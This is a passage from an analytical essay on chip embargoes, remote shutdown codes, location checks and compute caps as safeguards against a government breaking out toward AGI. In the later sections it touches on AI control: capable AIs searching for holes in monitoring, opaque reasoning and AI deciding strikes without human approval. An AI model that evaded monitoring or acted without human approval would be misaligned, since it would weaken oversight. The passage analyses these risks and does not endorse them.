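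The partners can use the lead only by racing, which many of them will have signed the agreement to avoid. A coalition that restarts development to beat a defector gives up some of the caution it was trying to protect. It may also hesitate, and the less compute it has relative to the defector, the less time it has to decide.

### Running AGI takes chips too

A government that has built AGI still has to run it, and using it to do most of a country's intellectual work could take far more chips than building it did. A cutoff would then limit how much the defector could do with its AGI. If the capacity to run AI agents kept growing 4.6-fold a year, after two years a defector stuck with its old chips would have less than 5% of the agent capacity it could have expected without the cutoff.

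Whether this would restrain the defector depends on how many chips each AI worker needs, and estimates of that could be wrong by orders of magnitude. Dean's figures for 2027 imply that one H100e could run about one superintelligent researcher at 50 times human thinking speed. At that rate, even the small importer could run more than 100,000 of them. But if each AI worker needed ten H100e (an invented figure) to think at human speed, the large importer's 3.8 million H100e would support only 380,000 workers. They could staff a formidable research institute, but would be far too few to run a large economy.

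Some uses of AGI would need few workers of any kind. Anthropic expects a government to field a new ability to target autonomously, find software flaws or coordinate drone swarms "in weeks, not years". A defector that gained a military advantage this way could use it to end the embargo. The chip shortage would slow its economic gains more than its cyberattacks.

AGI might also get round the shortage by making better use of each chip. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* credits better algorithms with about half of AI's improvement since 2020. Finding better algorithms takes chips too, but a defector with half its expected compute only needs to double the efficiency of its algorithms. At the usual threefold improvement a year, that would take under eight months. The partners' algorithms would improve as well, so this helps the defector reach a fixed level of ability more than it helps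 the defector keep up with its partners.

Using AI to help build chips would take longer, and how long would depend on what factories the defector already had. Anthropic expects advanced models to shorten semiconductor research and development. A chipmaker would probably gain most quickly by improving its yield. Wang and colleagues estimate that only about a quarter of CXMT's HBM output is usable, so an AI that raised this to three quarters would triple the supply from the same wafers and mostly the same machines. Based on the lag Epoch AI assumes between starting a memory wafer and finishing a chip, the first extra chips would arrive in around five months, or about eight if SMIC also had to make more dies.

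Huawei's chips are also better at running models than you would expect from their H100e values. Epoch AI expects Huawei's 2028 production with Chinese HBM to equal 2.8 million H100s by how fast the chips can read memory, compared with about one million by arithmetic speed. A chipmaker could therefore run a finished AGI more widely than you would expect from the usual count. An importer doesn't have these options, because even with a perfect chip design it would have to build a factory and find machines for it, which takes years unless AGI also transforms construction and toolmaking.

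### Fear of a later loss

A slow cutoff may also deter a government that doubts its breakout will succeed. Suppose success is worth g to it and makes the cutoff harmless, while failure leaves it with a loss l from years without chips. If p is the chance of success, defecting pays when

p × g > (1 − p) × l, or p > l / (g + l)

If the government values the gain and the loss equally, it needs more than a 50% chance of success. If it thinks the gain is nine times as large as the loss, a chance above 10% is enough. If it expects AGI to determine the course of the next century, even a very small chance is enough.

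The defector's calculation also depends on its partners' record of keeping up embargoes. If it sees only a 50% chance that they will keep this one up, its expected loss halves. The chance of success it needs falls from 50% to 33% when gain and loss are equal, and from 10% to about 5% when the gain is nine times as large. American limits on chip-design software lasted under six weeks in 2025, so a government could reasonably doubt that an embargo would last for years.

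The formula assumes that a government loses nothing by staying in the agreement. Forethought describes why that may be false. If one secret project could reach superintelligence within a week, a government that suspects others of planning one will be tempted to move first. A chip embargo would seem mild to it compared with the prospect of being overpowered.

Deterrence should work best on a small importer that is years from AGI, unlikely to succeed, and dependent on foreign suppliers for every chip. It should work worst on a large importer nine months from AGI, which a cutoff would also barely delay. Of the two biggest powers, China would have more to fear from a cutoff than the United States. Epoch AI estimates that China's economy is 2.7 times as exposed to shocks in semiconductor supply as the US economy.

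## Arrangements that would speed up a cutoff or slow a breakout

A cutoff works slowly because it leaves the defector's installed chips running. Partners could make it work faster by giving themselves a way to disable those chips, or by keeping every member's stock small. They would have to arrange either one before anyone defected, while each member still had reason to cooperate.

The large importer in the last comparison would have finished in nine months, and a halt to deliveries delayed it by only six or seven weeks. The delay would be far longer if the partners could also disable some of its chips on the first day:

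| Chips disabled on the first day | Delay to AGI |
|---|---|
| None | 6 to 7 weeks |
| Half | 8 to 17 months |
| Nine tenths | 2 to 10 years |

As before, the shorter delays apply if algorithms improve threefold a year and the longer ones if they don't improve. The delays in the last two rows also depend on the partners stopping the chips awaiting installation. If the partners stopped only deliveries, it would take two and a half years for a defector to fall to a tenth of its expected compute.

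### Chips that need a rival's permission

A cutoff could reach chips already installed if they were built to stop working without a regular code from another government. Kokotajlo describes the idea in *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. American chips would need codes from China, and Chinese chips would need codes from the United States. If one country defected, the other would stop sending codes.

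How quickly these chips stop working depends on how long each code lasts. If a code lasts 30 days and chips renew on different days, half the defector's chips stop within about 15 days and all of them within 30. That is fast enough to interrupt a nine-month breakout but too slow for one that takes two weeks. Daily codes would stop the chips sooner, but a network fault or a diplomatic quarrel could then halt a country's data centres within a day.

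Chips that need codes to keep running are so far only a proposal. Nvidia's location software, the nearest thing in use, cannot switch a chip off. If every new chip needed codes and the world's stock of compute kept growing 2.5-fold a year, 60% of that compute would need them after one year and 84% after two. But older chips would keep running without codes, including China's existing stock, which is equivalent to about 3 million H100s. Scher and colleagues doubt that a remote software update could add the requirement to older chips, because owners could choose not to install it.

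A government would have the chips in its own buildings for years, and Forethought warns that it could secretly disable the shutdown mechanism before breaking away. A defector with its own chip factories could also start making chips without the mechanism.

Built-in controls can also create new weaknesses. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* cites the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption chip with a built-in way for the US government to listen in. In 1994 a researcher at AT&T revealed a major flaw in it, and only one commercial phone ever used it. A flaw in a lock on AI chips could let criminals or a hostile state shut down data centres. If the defector stole the key that signs the codes, it could keep its own chips running indefinitely.

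### Knowing where the chips are

Location checks require less of governments, because they show where a chip is without controlling it. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) favours a method in which a trusted computer sends the chip a message and times the reply. Light in an optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip over fibre takes no more than 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within about 1,000 kilometres. A smuggler can delay the reply, which makes the chip look farther away, but cannot make the reply arrive early. The weak point is the secret key that the chip uses to sign its replies, because anyone who extracted it could answer from another machine in the right place.

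Dorsey reports a demonstration on H100s, so the method can work on at least some chips already in use. But it would do little against an open breakout, because the defector's chips would stop replying. It helps more in the years before a breakout, by exposing smuggling early, which keeps the defector's starting stock of chips smaller.

Nvidia will require certain overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). In Congress, Tim Scott's approval was the last one needed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). The three bills appear to include the Chip Security Act.

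The requirement has loosened between versions. An amendment filed with the House Rules Committee (2025) would have required chips to have a mechanism "that permits location verification" before they could be exported. The later version that Rehman quotes calls for a mechanism that can reveal illegal diversion, and audits at the buyer's site count as such a mechanism.

### American chips in Mongolia, Chinese chips in Canada

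Plan A, the arrangement in *AI 2040*, combines codes with a cruder method, which is to build each country's new data centres within the other's reach. After the deal, the United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China would build its own in Canada, next to the United States. If the deal collapsed, each country could seize the other's sites. Kokotajlo presumes that the staff would destroy the chips first to prevent their capture. Each country would then lose its new chips without anyone firing missiles at data centres outside Washington, a step he fears could start a world war.

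The United States and China would also each keep some chips in reserve, out of the other's reach. The reserves would match each side's share of compute before the deal, so that if the deal collapsed, the balance of power would return to roughly what it had been. In Forethought's scenario, the United States would hold 80% of the reserves, China 8% and everyone else 12%. Their shares of all compute in 2040 would be 35%, 20% and 45%. Destroying everything except the reserves would therefore raise the American advantage over China from less than two to one to ten to one, so China might reasonably see the reserves as poor insurance.

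If it worked, destroying the new chips would stretch a two-week software intelligence explosion in 2033 back towards a year. It would not restore the full year, because companies under Plan A publish new algorithms even when regulators forbid their use, and a defector could use them at once. The partners would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, or the defector could quickly replace the chips.

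Detecting a violation and responding to it would have to happen within days. To catch violations in time, Kokotajlo proposes publishing research data centres' activity live, so that rival companies and governments can watch it. Monthly audits could give a cheat a month before the next visit. But Forethought points out that a defector might use millions of capable AIs to look for holes in the monitoring. The defector could also copy its model weights elsewhere and send troops to defend the sites.

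Forethought worries most that nobody would go through with destroying a rival's data centres. Nuclear deterrence works because a country that strikes first expects retaliation. Under Plan A, the country striking first is trying to stop a violation, so the fear of retaliation protects the violator. If the United States defected, China could destroy the American data centres and lose its own, or keep its own and join the race. The loss from striking would be certain and immediate, and it would grow as the economy came to depend on AI.

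Kokotajlo wants any government that eliminates a rival's compute to suffer heavy losses itself, so that none would do it over a tariff dispute. He expects that a country that feared imminent conquest would accept those losses. He also concedes that governments might let a project go ahead because they thought it was probably safe, and that they could be wrong. Forethought suggests letting AI systems decide whether to bomb the data centres, without human approval. This would prevent hesitation, but people would lose their last chance to catch a false alarm.

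### Would governments accept it?

Plan A also needs two willing hosts. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that it treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations rather than sovereign countries. Kokotajlo replies that other countries could replace them and that many would want to, because a host would gain money and some power over AI. That power includes the ability to destroy the chips on its own, so every new host adds another government that could end the deal.

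The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that leaders would refuse to put their economies at a rival's mercy. The plan has no procedure for settling disputes before someone uses the switch. Experts might argue for weeks over whether a training method was dangerous, whereas radar can show that missiles are in the air. A government could also use the switch for unrelated reasons, such as a belief that its own economy depended less on AI chips than its rival's did. The AI Futures Project replied that it would welcome a better procedure, and that even a loose arrangement is better than none.

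Chinese companies already accept a mild form of foreign control when they rent the equivalent of a million H100 chips abroad, because the owners can close their accounts. In return, they get to use chips they could not otherwise get. The Chinese government has been warier, and in 2025 it summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the H20 chip. Governments will probably accept foreign control over some extra compute long before they accept it over all their compute.

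### Smaller stocks in inspected buildings

The other approach is to slow the breakout. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would forbid training runs above 10^24 operations, about a quarter of the number used to train DeepSeek's R1. Runs above 10^22 would need approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility.

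The last rule makes small hidden clusters nearly harmless for now. At 40% of their rated speed, 16 H100s would need two and a half years to reach 10^24 operations. But China's 3 million H100 equivalents would need only about seven minutes if they could all work together. The limit on training therefore gives partners little time to respond once a country decides to ignore it.

Gathering chips in monitored buildings mainly shortens the time it takes to notice a breakout. Inspectors would see a forbidden training run begin, or at least know that they had been locked out. Gathering the chips does not shorten the cutoff lag, because they remain on the defector's territory. It could even help the defector, whose chips would already be in large sites instead of scattered among hundreds of companies. But the partners would know where the chips were if they decided to attack them.

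Governments would first have to find the chips. Scher and colleagues propose using sales records, power consumption, whistleblowers and surprise inspections. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the technology for monitoring the data centres under Plan A is one to two years from being ready. Until then, inspectors would need regular physical access.

A cap on each country's total stock changes the breakout time more directly. Suppose an agreement had capped the large importer's 3 million H100e before it broke away, and it then got no new chips:

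| Breakout time wanted | Largest stock it could keep (H100e) |
|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.7 to 1.6 million |
| 3 years | 0.2 to 1.1 million |

The lower figures are based on algorithms improving threefold a year. Even the two-year target would require the importer to give up between half and three quarters of its chips. No country has agreed to any such arrangement.

### A margin of two to three years

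In September 2026 a writer on the forum LessWrong proposed setting the limits by breakout time, as the Iran deal did. The agreement would ban any model from which a skilled, well-funded team could reach dangerous capabilities in less than two to three years. AI would count as dangerous if it could improve itself without human help, or if it could carry out biological attacks or help someone do so.

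The proposed margin of two to three years is longer than the one-year margin in the Iran deal because AI progress speeds itself up, which makes it harder to predict than enrichment. The aim is to be confident of having at least one year, since governments and international bodies act slowly. Partners who plan for three years and are wrong by a factor of three might still have one year, whereas the same error in a one-year plan would leave them with four months.

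That allows for an estimate three times too long, but the error may be larger. Lifland and colleagues' forecasts for a superhuman AI researcher range from 3 to 20 months, nearly a sevenfold difference.

The target would also require destroying the weights of the strongest models, including GPT-6, because the author thinks the best models are only one to two years from improving themselves. Deleting them could set a defector back only to the level of the best open-weight models, which the author estimates are six to eight months behind. Researchers would also remember how they had trained the deleted models. Most of the remaining margin would have to come from limits on chips and research. The author treats chips and model strength as a trade-off, so governments could allow a stronger model if they allowed fewer chips.

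The ceiling would move as circumstances changed. If someone leaked a more efficient training method, the agreement's overseers could order the strongest permitted models destroyed. If someone released a model above the ceiling, the overseers could lower the cap on chips. Each time, they would be asking members to give up something valuable because of what someone else had done, and a member that refused might be the next to defect.

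### More chips or a slower breakout

Plan A deliberately adds chips, although they make a breakout faster. Kokotajlo expects safer AI designs to need more compute, perhaps ten times as much. For example, models that reason in readable text may be less efficient than models whose reasoning nobody can follow. Extra chips would supply that compute and would also let people use AI more widely without making it more capable.

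Forethought leans towards the opposite arrangement, at least to begin with. Governments would ban new chips and chip factories, and let software improve slowly. If the deal collapsed, a defector would have to build or buy more chips before it could speed up much, and an embargo could stop it from buying them. Governments could also allow more chips later if they changed their minds, whereas they would find it very hard to destroy chips that their economies had come to need.

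Kokotajlo calls this a reasonable alternative. His main objection is that nobody can uninvent an algorithm. New methods could also leak to hidden projects or break the techniques that keep AI under control. If the aim is to allow time for a cutoff to work, freezing chips looks better, because it does not depend on a government wrecking its own economy within days.

But the two sides would have to agree on the level at which to freeze compute. If each kept what it had, the American lead of more than ten to one would become permanent, and China would have little reason to sign. If both were limited to China's 3 million H100 equivalents, the United States would have to give up more than nine tenths of its compute.
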